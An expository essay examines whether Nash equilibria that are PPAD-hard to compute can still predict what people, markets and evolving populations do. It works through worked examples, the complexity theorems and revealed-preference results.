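# Can equilibria that are too hard to compute predict what bounded agents do?

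## What is a Nash equilibrium, and how hard is it to find?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Game theorists usually predict behavior by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The best-known kind is named after John Nash, who proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. His proof gives no fast way to find it. In the mid-2000s computer scientists produced strong evidence that no fast general method exists, and some of them concluded that if a computer cannot find the equilibrium, there is little reason to expect people, markets or software agents to play it. Whether that follows depends on what an equilibrium is and what the hardness theorems establish.

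### Games, mixed strategies and equilibria

In its simplest form, a game has a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a number (a payoff) for each player at every combination of actions. All players choose at once. With two players, the payoffs fit in a table, where one player (Row) picks the row and the other (Column) picks the column. Each cell in the game below shows Row's payoff, then Column's.

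| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Heads | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays Tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants the two choices to match, preferably on Heads, and Column wants them to differ. A best response is an action that earns a player the most against what the other is doing. If Column plays Heads, Row's best response is Heads. Column then prefers Tails, so Row switches to Tails, and Column goes back to Heads. The cycle then repeats, so no pair of single actions is stable.

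Some games have an equilibrium only if players can randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player and mixed or not, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

To find the equilibrium, let *q* be the probability that Column plays Heads. Row then earns 2*q* on average from Heads and 1 − *q* from Tails. If either were larger, Row would play only that action and the chase would start again, so the two must be equal: 2*q* = 1 − *q*, which gives *q* = 1/3. Now let *p* be the probability that Row plays Heads. Column earns 1 − *p* on average from Heads and *p* from Tails. These must also be equal, so *p* = 1/2. Row averages 2/3 and Column 1/2, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

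In this calculation, each player's mix depends only on the other player's payoffs. If Row's prize for matching on Heads rises from 2 to 9, Row still plays Heads half the time, but Column cuts Heads from 1/3 to 1/10. At the original equilibrium, every mix earns Row the same 2/3, so Row has no reason to prefer 1/2. That figure matters only because any other would give Column a reason to change. Players therefore can't work out their own mixes in isolation, and in large games this mutual dependence is what makes an equilibrium hard to find.

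An approximate equilibrium is often enough. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone. Suppose both players above toss fair coins. Row averages 3/4 and could get 1 by always playing Heads, while Column cannot gain by deviating, so the coin tosses form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1/4. Even when no player has much to gain by deviating, the strategies may be far from any exact equilibrium.

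In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a general-sum game the players' interests may partly agree. Roughgarden's (2017) *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* gives the example of two friends choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Each prefers a different one. If they eat together, the friend who prefers that restaurant gets 2 and the other gets 1, and if they eat apart, both get 0. The game has three equilibria: both go Italian, both go Thai, or each independently picks their own favorite with probability 2/3. In the third, they eat apart with probability 5/9.

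### Trying every possibility

The arithmetic in the Heads-and-Tails game was easy because both players clearly had to use both actions. A player's support is the set of actions the player uses with positive probability. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) explains that anyone who knows both supports in a two-player game can quickly find the probabilities. Every action in a player's support must give that player the same expected payoff, and no action outside it may give more. These conditions form a system of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can easily solve. One way to find an equilibrium is therefore to try every pair of supports until one works.

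If each player has two actions, there are three possible supports per player and nine pairs of supports. With 50 actions each, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, supports per player and about 10³⁰ pairs. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all. Faster hardware barely helps, because giving each player one more action quadruples the number of pairs.

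### The zero-sum shortcut

Two-player zero-sum games escape this search altogether. Suppose Row has to announce a mixed strategy before Column moves. Column's aims are exactly opposed to Row's, so Row knows that Column will answer with whichever column is worst for Row. Row's problem is therefore to choose probabilities *x*ᵢ that make the worst case as good as possible. Writing *A*ᵢⱼ for Row's payoff at row *i* and column *j*, Row must

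maximize *v*, subject to *v* ≤ Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ for every column *j*.

This is a linear program, meaning it maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and fast algorithms exist for solving it. With 50 actions it has 51 unknowns, and a laptop solves it immediately. Column solves a mirror-image program. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, from the 1920s, guarantees that both programs have the same value, so moving first is no disadvantage and the two solutions together form a Nash equilibrium. All equilibria of such a game also give each player the same payoff, so the restaurant problem of which one to expect does not arise.

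The shortcut works only if Column wants to minimize Row's payoff. In a general-sum game Column has a separate goal, so Row can't predict Column's play by assuming the worst. The shortcut also fails for zero-sum games with three players. Roughgarden points out that any two-player general-sum game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who has only one action and whose payoff is the negative of the others' total.

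### Following a path

In 1964, Lemke and Howson published a cleverer procedure for two-player general-sum games than trying all the supports. It gives each action of either player a label, so the Heads-and-Tails game has four labels. A pair of strategies carries an action's label if the action's owner is not using it, or if the action is a best response to the other player's strategy. A pair that carries every label is an equilibrium, since each action in use is then a best response. The one exception is the artificial starting position, which carries every label because neither player has put weight on any action.

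The algorithm starts at the blank position and drops one label by putting weight on the corresponding action. It increases that weight until a new label appears. If the new label is the one it dropped first, the search ends. Otherwise, the new label duplicates one already present, and the algorithm drops the older copy and continues. Each position has exactly one way forward and one way back.

In the Heads-and-Tails game the whole thing takes four steps:

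1. Row starts with Heads alone.
2. Column brings in Tails, the best response to Heads.
3. Row adds Tails until Column is indifferent, which happens at half and half.
4. Column adds Heads until Row's Heads pays as well as Row's Tails, at 1/3, and that is the equilibrium.

The path always ends at an equilibrium. Once a fixed rule breaks any ties, every intermediate position has exactly two neighbors and the starting position has one. A path without forks cannot run back into itself, and there are finitely many positions, so the path must stop somewhere other than where it began. It can stop only at an equilibrium, which gives a second proof of Nash's theorem for two players. But the path can be very long. Roughgarden notes that in some games its length is exponential in the size of the game.

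### PPAD and the completeness theorems

In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou stated the path-following problem without the game. It concerns a directed graph in which every node has at most one predecessor and at most one successor, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The graph is described only by two small circuits, one that computes a node's successor and one that computes its predecessor. Given a node where a line starts, the problem is to find any other end of a line. Another end must exist, but if each node's name is 100 bits long, there can be about 10³⁰ nodes, and the obvious method, following the line from the given node, may visit a large part of them.

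This problem is called End of the Line, and PPAD (for "polynomial parity argument, directed version") is the class of all search problems that reduce to it. One problem reduces to another if there is a fast way to translate each instance of the first into an instance of the second, and to translate any solution back. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

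The Lemke–Howson path puts two-player Nash equilibrium inside PPAD. The deeper results show that finding an equilibrium is also as hard as any problem in PPAD. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) presents the theorem that the problem is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players. With three players the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, which means they cannot be written out in full, so the theorem concerns ε-Nash equilibria with an extremely small ε. Chen and Deng then proved completeness for two players, where an exact equilibrium can always be written in fractions. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007), completeness was proved first for four players, soon after for three (by two teams independently), and last for two. Later work extended the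 result to looser approximations.

Such a theorem is possible because payoffs can force players to do arithmetic. In one component of the construction by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, each player chooses "stop" or "go", and players *x*, *y* and *z* choose "go" with probabilities *X*, *Y* and *Z*. A fourth player, *w*, expects a payoff of *X*·*Y* from stopping and *Z* from going, while *z* gets a higher payoff by doing the opposite of *w*. If *Z* were above *X*·*Y*, *w* would go and *z* would stop, making *Z* zero. If *Z* were below *X*·*Y*, *w* would stop and *z* would go, making *Z* one. Both cases are contradictory, so *Z* must equal *X*·*Y* in any equilibrium. Enough of these components can encode an End of the Line instance, and further steps reduce the number of players to three. Chen and Deng noticed that the construction needs multiplication only by constants, and that two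 players are then enough.

Finding an equilibrium needed a new complexity class because the problem is probably not NP-hard, the usual standard of difficulty. NP is the class of search problems whose solutions are quick to check. Its hardest members, such as finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, are difficult because there may be no solution. A game always has an equilibrium, and Nimrod Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed why this is an obstacle to proving NP-hardness. Suppose a reduction turned each list of conditions into a game, and turned each equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the answer "none exists". Then for every unsatisfiable list, an equilibrium of its game would be a short, easily checked proof of unsatisfiability. Complexity theorists do not believe that such proofs exist in general, because NP would then equal co-NP. The obstacle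 disappears for questions that can have the answer "no". For example, finding an equilibrium that gives both players at least some stated payoff is NP-hard.

### What the theorems assume

Here, a problem is "intractable" if no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning within *c*·*n*ᵏ steps for inputs of length *n* and some fixed *c* and *k*. The theorems therefore concern the worst case and leave open whether most games are easy. They also concern how running time grows with the size of the game, so no single game is intractable in this sense. The theorems don't rule out solving a particular game with 50 actions per player on a desktop machine this year.

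The theorems measure a game's size by its payoff table, which they assume is written out in full. For many interesting games, the table is too large for anyone to write. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou remark that chess fits the format only if each player's "action" is a complete map from positions to moves, and they concede that this is not very helpful for analyzing chess. Even a method that is fast relative to such a table is useless in practice, so a problem that is "easy" in the theorems' sense can still be infeasible to solve. When the table is small, a "hard" problem can still be manageable.

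Finally, nobody has proved that PPAD contains any hard problems. PPAD would be easy if P = NP (if every problem with quickly checkable solutions were also quick to solve), and it might be easy even if P and NP differ. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou are slightly less confident that PPAD contains hard problems than that NP-complete problems are hard. Part of the evidence for hardness is that decades of effort have produced no efficient general algorithm for a problem in PPAD, finding approximate fixed points (points that a continuous function barely moves). There is also a proof that any algorithm that can only evaluate the function, without inspecting its description, needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case. This does not rule out an efficient algorithm that does inspect the description.

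The newer evidence that equilibria are hard to find comes from cryptography. Researchers build a line whose nodes are the successive stages of a long computation, each of which can be checked. A fast way to find the end of the line would then be a shortcut through the computation. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of such results. The earliest, from 2015, relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, the very strong assumption that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell apart two that do the same thing. A 2026 result by Choudhuri assumes only that the Short Integer Solution problem is hard. That problem is to find a small whole-number combination of given vectors that equals zero in modular arithmetic. Cryptographers already rely on its hardness, which a fast algorithm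 for finding equilibria in all two-player games would refute.

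## Why would a hard-to-find equilibrium be a bad prediction?

The PPAD theorems are about computers that read a payoff table and must output an equilibrium. Game theorists use equilibria to predict what people, firms and software will do, and few players of any kind ever see such a table. It takes some further premises to turn the theorems into a complaint about the predictions. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

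1. Players, and the markets that connect them, are computing processes with feasible resources. The number of players, the number of rounds and the computation behind each move grow at most polynomially with the size of the game.
2. To predict a Nash equilibrium is to claim that the players will arrive at one in a reasonable time.
3. No feasible computing process finds a Nash equilibrium in every game.
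4. Therefore, the bare fact that a situation is a game is not enough reason to expect a Nash equilibrium in it.

Premise 3 depends on the unproved hardness of PPAD. It covers a crowd as well as a single machine, because a computer can imitate the crowd. Roughgarden spells this out in his 2009 survey. If a program can reproduce how one person picks a strategy, it can do the same for every player in turn, round after round, and the total running time is still polynomial. A crowd that always settled quickly would therefore amount to a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. (This assumes that human thought has no powers that computers lack, which some people dispute.)

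Splitting the search among many people doesn't help much either. In a game with 50 actions per player, a machine that checks a billion pairs of supports a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. If all 8 billion people on Earth each ran such a machine and shared the search, they would still need about 5,000 years. With ten more actions per player, they would need about 5 billion years. Every known cleverer method also becomes impractically slow on some games.

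Many game theorists would object to premise 2 first, because they treat an equilibrium as a resting point and make no claim about how or when play reaches it.

### From Rabin to the laptop

The complaint is much older than PPAD. Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, traces it to Michael Rabin, who proved in 1957 that some games have equilibrium strategies that no program can compute, however long it runs. As an illustration, suppose one player names a computer program and the other bets on whether it will ever stop. A perfect strategy exists, since every program either stops or doesn't, but no program can give the right answer in every case. This is only an illustration because nobody could always settle the bet. Ken Binmore proved a result like Rabin's in 1987 and called it a trivial adaptation of the standard argument about whether programs stop.

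Rust was not impressed by these proofs, since they show only that such games exist. He wanted to know whether equilibria are computable in the games people actually play. John Nachbar's 1993 result came somewhat closer to addressing this. It shows that when two players play each other repeatedly and care enough about later rounds, no program can work out a best response to every fixed strategy the opponent might use.

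An equilibrium of a game with a finite payoff table can always be computed, because the search through supports eventually finishes. The PPAD theorems gave a reason to worry about these games too, because the computation may take too long.

Rust describes an informal version of this argument from the 1970s, when economists asked how the "man on the street" could follow a theory whose equations needed a supercomputer. He found this easy to dismiss, because computers at the time could not recognize faces or understand speech, which the man on the street did without effort. Computers can now do both, but his objection was fair, because one economist's failure to solve a model proves little about anyone else. The objection doesn't apply to a theorem about all algorithms, since such a theorem doesn't depend on how clever the economist was.

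In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou ask that an equilibrium concept exist in every game, be a natural and credible prediction, and be efficiently computable. They call it "ludicrous" to expect players to arrive at an equilibrium if calculating it would outlast the universe. The main advantage of Nash's concept is that it guarantees an equilibrium in every game, but that guarantee is worth less if players cannot reach the equilibrium in some of those games. Daskalakis (2017) summarized this point on a lecture slide as "Universality requires tractability".

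The same slide credits the computer scientist Kamal Jain with the best-known form of the argument. The blog post *The Tractability of Market Equilibria* (April 2009) quotes it as "If your laptop can't find it, neither can the market." The slide's wording is slightly different, and neither source gives an occasion when Jain said it.

The game theorist Ehud Kalai asked nearly the same question in the *Technical Perspective* that accompanied the article by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou. He added that the players have a harder task than the computer. In the theorems, an algorithm can coordinate everyone from the center, while real players are dispersed and must find the equilibrium without a coordinator. In the Heads-and-Tails game, for example, how often Column should play Heads depends on Row's prize for matching on Heads, which perhaps only Row knows.

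### Prices that clear a market

Economists similarly predict that prices will reach a Walrasian equilibrium, where the amount of each good that people want to buy equals the amount that others want to sell. In the textbook story, an auctioneer computes these prices. Each trader's problem may be easy, since a shopper needs only the posted prices and a budget. Finding the equilibrium prices is the hard part, and a real economy has no auctioneer to do it.

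Oskar Lange, who defended central planning, and Friedrich Hayek, who thought it impossible, agreed that the arithmetic was not the obstacle. Lange wrote in 1967 that a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. Hayek said in 1974 that the real difficulty was collecting the facts, and that computers could easily do the rest. Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt this. Rust reports that computing approximate equilibrium prices would be intractable in general, even if all traders truthfully told a central planner everything they knew. Daskalakis lists a related result that finding the prices is PPAD-hard in markets with complements, which are goods people want together, such as printers and ink.

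Robert Axtell's *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005) had already used this to argue against the Walrasian picture. Its abstract, reproduced in DeLong's *Must-read* (2016), calls the picture implausible because the algorithms for computing the prices take more than polynomial time. Axtell replaces the auctioneer with small groups of traders who meet, exchange goods and split up again. This trading always settles, but where it settles depends on the path it took. The same good sells at different prices, wealth shifts between people along the way, and at the end some group could still have done better by trading only among themselves.

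Like the laptop slogan, Axtell's case against the auctioneer relies on an algorithm's worst case, which may look nothing like an actual economy. But his view can be checked against observed prices. A lasting spread of prices for the same good would favor Axtell, while a single price would favor Walras.

### How much follows

Critics of Nash equilibrium have drawn conclusions of very different strength from the hardness results. The most modest comes from the computer scientist Noam Nisan, who says in Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* that anyone who thinks an equilibrium will be easy to find in a game has to "provide the argument why it would be". He was commenting on a proof that no method of learning from past rounds leads quickly to even an approximate equilibrium in every game.

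The article also shows what such an argument might look like. Suppose 100 people each choose between a Chinese and an Italian restaurant, and each cares exactly who else turns up. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to divide them between the restaurants, and each diner may value every one differently. Now suppose they choose between two roads to work, and each driver cares only how many others take the same road. Then 200 numbers describe a driver's preferences completely. An economist could cite this structure as a reason to predict an equilibrium among the commuters, but would need some other reason to predict one among the diners.

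A stronger conclusion is that Nash equilibrium can't be relied on to predict behavior in all games. Roughgarden told MIT News in 2009 that the PPAD result formalizes the suspicion that Nash equilibrium won't predict rational behavior accurately in every strategic environment. Steps 1 to 4 support this conclusion if PPAD is hard and the other premises hold. Nisan's demand that each use of the concept have its own defense then follows, because there is no general reason to expect equilibrium.

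The strongest conclusion is that equilibrium will not occur. Papadimitriou told Communications of the ACM that the results undermine the use of Nash equilibrium as "what will happen in a game", which might still mean only that games don't always reach equilibrium. Daskalakis went further and, according to MIT News, believes that when an equilibrium is too hard to compute, the players probably haven't found it. The 2009 blog post that quoted Jain contains a still broader inference, that most real markets are inherently unstable for all practical purposes.

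The theorems don't support a conclusion this strong. If PPAD is hard, then every fast algorithm fails on some games, but different algorithms may fail on different games. No single game is too hard for all of them, because a program can store that game's equilibrium in advance and print it. A program can do the same for any finite list of games, so an algorithm that failed on only finitely many could be patched into one that never fails. Each fast algorithm must therefore keep failing on larger and larger games.

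Somebody would still have to find the stored equilibrium first. As Rust writes, it is an empirical question whether existing computers can do that for a particular game in the time available. In *The Complexity of Computing Equilibria*, Papadimitriou claims intractability only for "large enough games", and the theorems don't establish how large that is.

The MIT News article overlooks this in its poker example. It calls the equilibrium of three-player poker intractably hard to calculate and adds that professionals don't seem to play it. But three-player Texas hold 'em has a fixed deck and fixed rules, so it is a single game, and the theorems don't apply to it. If professionals really are far from equilibrium, that is evidence about how they play, and it would be just as strong even if PPAD problems turned out to be easy to solve.

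A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how often equilibrium fails. Nisan told Quanta Magazine that people who assume an equilibrium in newly designed games, such as dating sites and online stock trading, will "very often" be wrong. He may be right, but showing it would require evidence about those games. Players can also reach an equilibrium that they could never have found themselves. For example, someone might design a game around a chosen equilibrium and then tell the players what that equilibrium is. Each player could quickly check that following the announcement is a best response if the others follow it too.

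### Whose computation?

Rust separates two questions that Jain's slogan about the laptop and the market treats as one: whether complexity stops people from behaving as economic theory describes, and whether it stops economists from modeling what people do. If the players can't reach an equilibrium, the prediction that they will is false. If only the forecaster can't compute it, the prediction may still be true, but nobody can work out in advance what behavior it implies.

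Players can reach an equilibrium that a forecaster can't find, because they know what they want and an outsider often doesn't. The simulation argument applies only to a forecaster who knows every player's payoffs and way of making decisions. A market might therefore settle on prices that no outside laptop could find, because nobody could give the laptop the right inputs. So the slogan is false if taken literally, but it is plausible for a laptop that has all the traders' information and can run long enough to imitate them.

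Even with full information, the forecaster may face a harder problem than the players, because the players only have to reach one equilibrium and the forecaster has to know which one. For example, a regulator might want to know whether any equilibrium gives both firms in a market at least a certain profit. The firms never have to solve this problem, which is NP-hard in general.

Economists can test after the fact whether play has reached an equilibrium, even in games where they could not have predicted it. If they know the payoffs and have seen how often each player uses each action, they can check whether anyone would gain by switching. With two players and 50 actions each, this means computing only 100 expected payoffs.

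### Roughgarden's caveats

Nash equilibrium may have a bigger problem than being hard to compute. Roughgarden points out that many general-sum games, like the friends' choice of restaurant, have several equilibria, which limits the concept's predictive power. If two people want to meet at a street corner in Manhattan, every corner is an equilibrium. These equilibria are easy to list, but the list doesn't predict where the two will meet.

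Roughgarden also thinks it isn't very helpful to criticize a concept without suggesting an alternative. That is sensible advice for someone who has to make a forecast today, but a forecast can be unreliable even if no one has a better one. His own suggestions include correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and each finds it worthwhile to comply. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel were the first to give computational complexity as a reason to prefer it. They took several questions about two-player games that are NP-hard for Nash equilibria and showed that fast algorithms answer them for correlated equilibria. Roughgarden concludes that more tractable concepts will suit some situations better, not that economists should discard Nash equilibrium.

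Roughgarden's remaining caveat is that a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium is weak evidence that people will play it. A laptop can easily solve two-player zero-sum games by linear programming, but people don't choose their moves that way. He would be more convinced by a simple rule that players could plausibly follow and that brings them to equilibrium quickly over repeated play. In two-player zero-sum games, players can do this by randomizing, favoring the actions that would have done well against the opponent's past choices.

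## Must anyone compute an equilibrium for it to describe behavior?

Game theorists have never agreed that predicting an equilibrium means predicting that the players will find one, yet the complaint about intractability assumes it does. In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash gave two interpretations of his equilibrium concept, and the players work out the equilibrium in only one of them. Neither interpretation appears in anything else he published, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar. The interpretation with reasoning players became standard, and the other stayed largely unknown for decades.

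### Players who reason

In the standard reading, rational players who know the full structure of the game play it once. According to Nash, a rational prediction of their behavior should be unique, the players should be able to deduce it, and a player who knows it should have no reason to act differently. Only an equilibrium meets the last requirement. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

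Intractability is a direct problem for this reading, because deducing an equilibrium takes computation. In a large enough game, players may know every payoff and still run out of time to deduce it. The uniqueness requirement fails even in some tiny games, such as the friends' choice of restaurant.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, replaced the deduction with conditions on what players know. A player's conjecture is the probability they assign to each of the other's actions. Aumann and Brandenburger treat a player's mixed strategy as other people's conjecture about that player, so nobody has to randomize. If each of two players knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

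If Column thinks that Row might play Heads, then Heads must be a best response to what Row expects, because Column knows what Row expects and knows that Row is rational. The same holds for every action that either player considers possible. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. In the Heads-and-Tails game, if Row expected Column to play Heads half the time, Row's only best response would be Heads. Column would then be certain that Row would play Heads and, being rational, would play Tails. Row would know this, so Row couldn't expect Heads half the time. Any expectations other than the equilibrium probabilities lead to a similar contradiction.

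With three or more players, two of them may disagree about what the third will do. The theorem therefore also assumes that everyone's beliefs derive from a common prior (the same probabilities before anyone gets private information) and that the conjectures are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The players in this theorem don't solve the game, because given the conjectures, each needs only a best response, which is easy to find from a payoff table. But the theorem assumes the players already know one another's conjectures. In a hard game, conjectures that meet its conditions form an equilibrium that no known algorithm can find quickly, and the theorem doesn't cover how strangers would come to hold them.

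### Advice worth following

An equilibrium can also serve as advice. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, the economist Eric van Damme describes a theory of rational behavior as recommending to each player a strategy that is best if everyone else follows the theory too. A theory that recommended anything else would be self-defeating, because a player who believed it would have a reason to disobey it.

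An adviser could run a computing cluster for a year to find an equilibrium and then publish it, and each player could quickly check it. Intractability limits which games the adviser can solve in time, but players can still follow good advice once they have it.

Advice to randomize has a separate problem, because a player at a mixed equilibrium loses nothing by ignoring the recommended probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi dealt with this by letting payoffs fluctuate slightly, so that each player has a small private reason, different each day, to lean toward one action. Each player then has a single best action on any given day, and over many days the frequencies of their actions are close to the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi showed that almost all equilibria can arise this way.

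### Two populations

Nash called his other reading "mass action". It assumes a large population for each position in the game, whose members meet at random and play repeatedly. They don't need to know the structure of the game or reason in complicated ways. They only learn from experience how well their own actions work.

Suppose 1,200 Row players and 1,200 Column players meet in random pairs to play the Heads-and-Tails game. 600 Rows always play Heads and the other 600 always play Tails, while 400 Columns always play Heads and the other 800 always play Tails. A Row who plays Heads wins 2 in a third of games, and a Row who plays Tails wins 1 in two-thirds of games, so both average 2/3. Every Column averages 1/2. These frequencies are the mixed equilibrium, although no individual randomizes and nobody knows what the other side wants.

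To stay at this equilibrium, people need only compare the payoffs they have received from their own actions. They can do this even in games whose payoff tables are too large to write down, but it can be slow. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it can take tens of thousands of tries to tell apart two actions whose average payoffs differ by 0.01.

A population that starts away from the equilibrium may not reach it. Suppose that 600 of the Columns play Heads instead of 400. Rows then average 1 from Heads and 1/2 from Tails, so some of them switch to Heads. That makes Tails better for Columns, who switch to it until fewer than 400 play Heads. Tails is then better for Rows, who start to switch back. Whether this cycle dies down depends on how people adjust.

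Nash showed that if how often people take each action has become stable, and people have learned which actions have the highest payoffs, then those frequencies form an equilibrium. This doesn't settle the question, because he assumed from the outset that each action has "a stable average frequency".

The economist Jörgen Weibull, also in Kuhn and colleagues, worked out when a population that settles down must be at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose people who reconsider tend to move toward better-than-average actions, including ones nobody currently uses. Then any state at which the population rests is a Nash equilibrium. If people only copy each other, they can get stuck at a state that isn't an equilibrium. For example, if all the Rows and all the Columns play Heads, every Column earns 0 and could earn 1 from Tails, but no Column is playing Tails for the others to copy. A few Columns trying Tails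 would be enough to move the population away from this state. Weibull proved that, under mild conditions on how people copy, any state that is stable against such small disturbances is an equilibrium. If every action is in use at the start and the process converges, it also converges to an equilibrium.

Peter Hammerstein and Reinhard Selten reached a similar conclusion about natural selection, in which no one calculates. In a standard genetic model with two genes, selection and mutation may never settle permanently, but if they do, they settle at a Nash equilibrium. Hammerstein and Selten compare evolution to a streetcar that may make several stops before it reaches the terminus.

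Under the mass-action reading, no individual has to calculate the equilibrium, but the population still has to search for it. A proof that the population eventually reaches equilibrium does not establish how long that takes. As Roughgarden argued, a computer can simulate the population, so if PPAD is hard, the population must take impractically long to reach equilibrium in some games.

### Acting as if

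Economists often defend unrealistic assumptions with an argument that Milton Friedman made in 1953. As Weibull summarizes it, only firms that maximize profit survive market competition in the long run. An economist may therefore treat firms as if they maximized profit, whatever their managers think they are doing. The usual illustration is an expert billiards player, who shoots as if solving equations of motion but may know no physics.

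This is a good answer to the objection that people don't calculate equilibria. The hardness theorems raise a different objection, because they concern what any feasible process can produce, including practice and selection. An ordinary billiards shot is easy for a computer to calculate, and the player also gets immediate feedback from a table that doesn't change.

Roughgarden's point about imitation applies here too. A computer could imitate unaided players, so if they quickly and reliably act as if they had found an equilibrium across a family of games, finding one in those games can't be intractable. The "as if" defense works where the games are easy enough, and economists need evidence about the particular games to show that they are.

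As Weibull notes, Friedman's survival argument covers only competition without strategic interaction. In a game, the most profitable strategy depends on what rivals do, so one that survived last year may do poorly now if rivals have changed theirs.

### Fitting an easy shopper to the data

Economists usually observe players' choices but not their payoffs. This suggests a different reply to the hardness results, which is that the players may have had payoffs that make an equilibrium easy to compute.

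Economic theory treats a shopper as someone who picks the best basket of goods that the budget allows, according to some utility function (a rule that gives each basket a score). When goods come in whole units, finding that basket is NP-hard in general. With 50 goods to take or leave, there are about 10¹⁵ baskets. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) proved in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* that any set of purchases consistent with some utility maximizer is also consistent with one whose utility function is easy to maximize. A record of purchases therefore cannot show that a shopper solved a hard problem.

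A simple construction shows how this can be true. Suppose a shopper bought basket A on a day when basket B was also affordable, and bought B on a day when C was affordable and A was not. These purchases rank A above B and B above C. A simpler shopper could score any basket by the best of A, B and C that it contains. This shopper never has to search through combinations of goods, because buying the first affordable basket in the order A, B, C is always optimal.

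The simple shopper would have made the same purchases. On the day of B, for example, any better basket would have had to contain A, which was unaffordable. The construction fails only if the choices go in a circle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, in which case no utility function fits, easy or hard. With 20 past purchases and 50 goods, the simple shopper needs roughly 20 × 50 = 1,000 steps to decide what to buy.

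### The same question for games

*On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2013) extended this approach to two-player games. An economist observes several pairs of mixed strategies, which may be different equilibria of one game, and looks for payoffs that would explain them all. To exclude some trivial explanations, every unused action must give a lower payoff than the actions in use. Because the strategies are known and only the payoffs are unknown, a linear program can check whether any payoffs fit.

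They then ask whether an easy game fits. They measure easiness by rank, the largest number of columns in a payoff table such that none is a weighted sum of the others. If one player's table has rank *k* and each player has *n* actions, a known algorithm finds the relevant equilibria in a number of steps that grows like *n* to a power proportional to *k*, which is manageable when *k* is small.

Barman and colleagues prove that if data fit some game, they also fit one whose rank is at most the number of observations. This is because Row's incentives at an observed equilibrium depend only on what each action earns on average against Column's mix. After seeing three of Column's mixes, an economist can replace Row's payoff table with any other that gives the same averages against those three, and one such table always has rank three or less. The rank can stay low even with many more observations,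 for example if each observed strategy uses only a few actions.

This gives a strange result when applied to a single observation of the Heads-and-Tails game. Row averages 2/3 from either action, and Column averages 1/2. A game that gives Row 2/3 and Column 1/2 whatever they do fits the observation perfectly. It is also very easy to solve, since neither player's actions affect the payoffs.

More varied data can require a game of higher rank, but a high rank doesn't make an equilibrium hard to find. In an example from Barman and colleagues, both players spread their choices evenly over their first two actions, then over their first three, and so on up to all *n*. Any game that fits these observations has rank at least *n* − 1. They take this as a strong suggestion that some data fit only hard games, which would make games different from shopping. But the same observations also fit a game in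 which both players win 1 if they pick the same action and nothing otherwise, and an equilibrium of that game is easy to find.

Adam Galambos asked how hard the economist's own task is when the data consist of single actions. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, considers players who face several related games, each offering only some of their actions. The economist looks for preferences under which the combinations they chose are equilibria and the combinations they didn't choose are not. In one of his examples, Row has the actions U and D, and Column has L, M and R:

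| Row can play | Column can play | They choose |
|---|---|---|
| U or D | L or M | D and L |
| U or D | M or R | U and R |
| U | L or M | U and M |
| D | M or R | D and M |

The last two games show that Column prefers M to L against U, and M to R against D. If Row prefers U to D against M, then U and M is an equilibrium of the first game. If Row prefers D to U against M, then D and M is an equilibrium of the second game. The players chose neither, so no preferences fit their choices.

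Each unchosen combination of actions shows that at least one player wanted to deviate from it, but not which player or to which action. Galambos proved that deciding whether any preferences satisfy all these "or" conditions is NP-complete, even with two players. The problem becomes tractable if the data also include every game in which one player chooses while the others' actions stay fixed, because these games show the missing preferences. Galambos assumes that the economist sees every combination the players would accept. Without that assumption, the contradiction in the example disappears. Barman and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting unobserved combinations be equilibria too.

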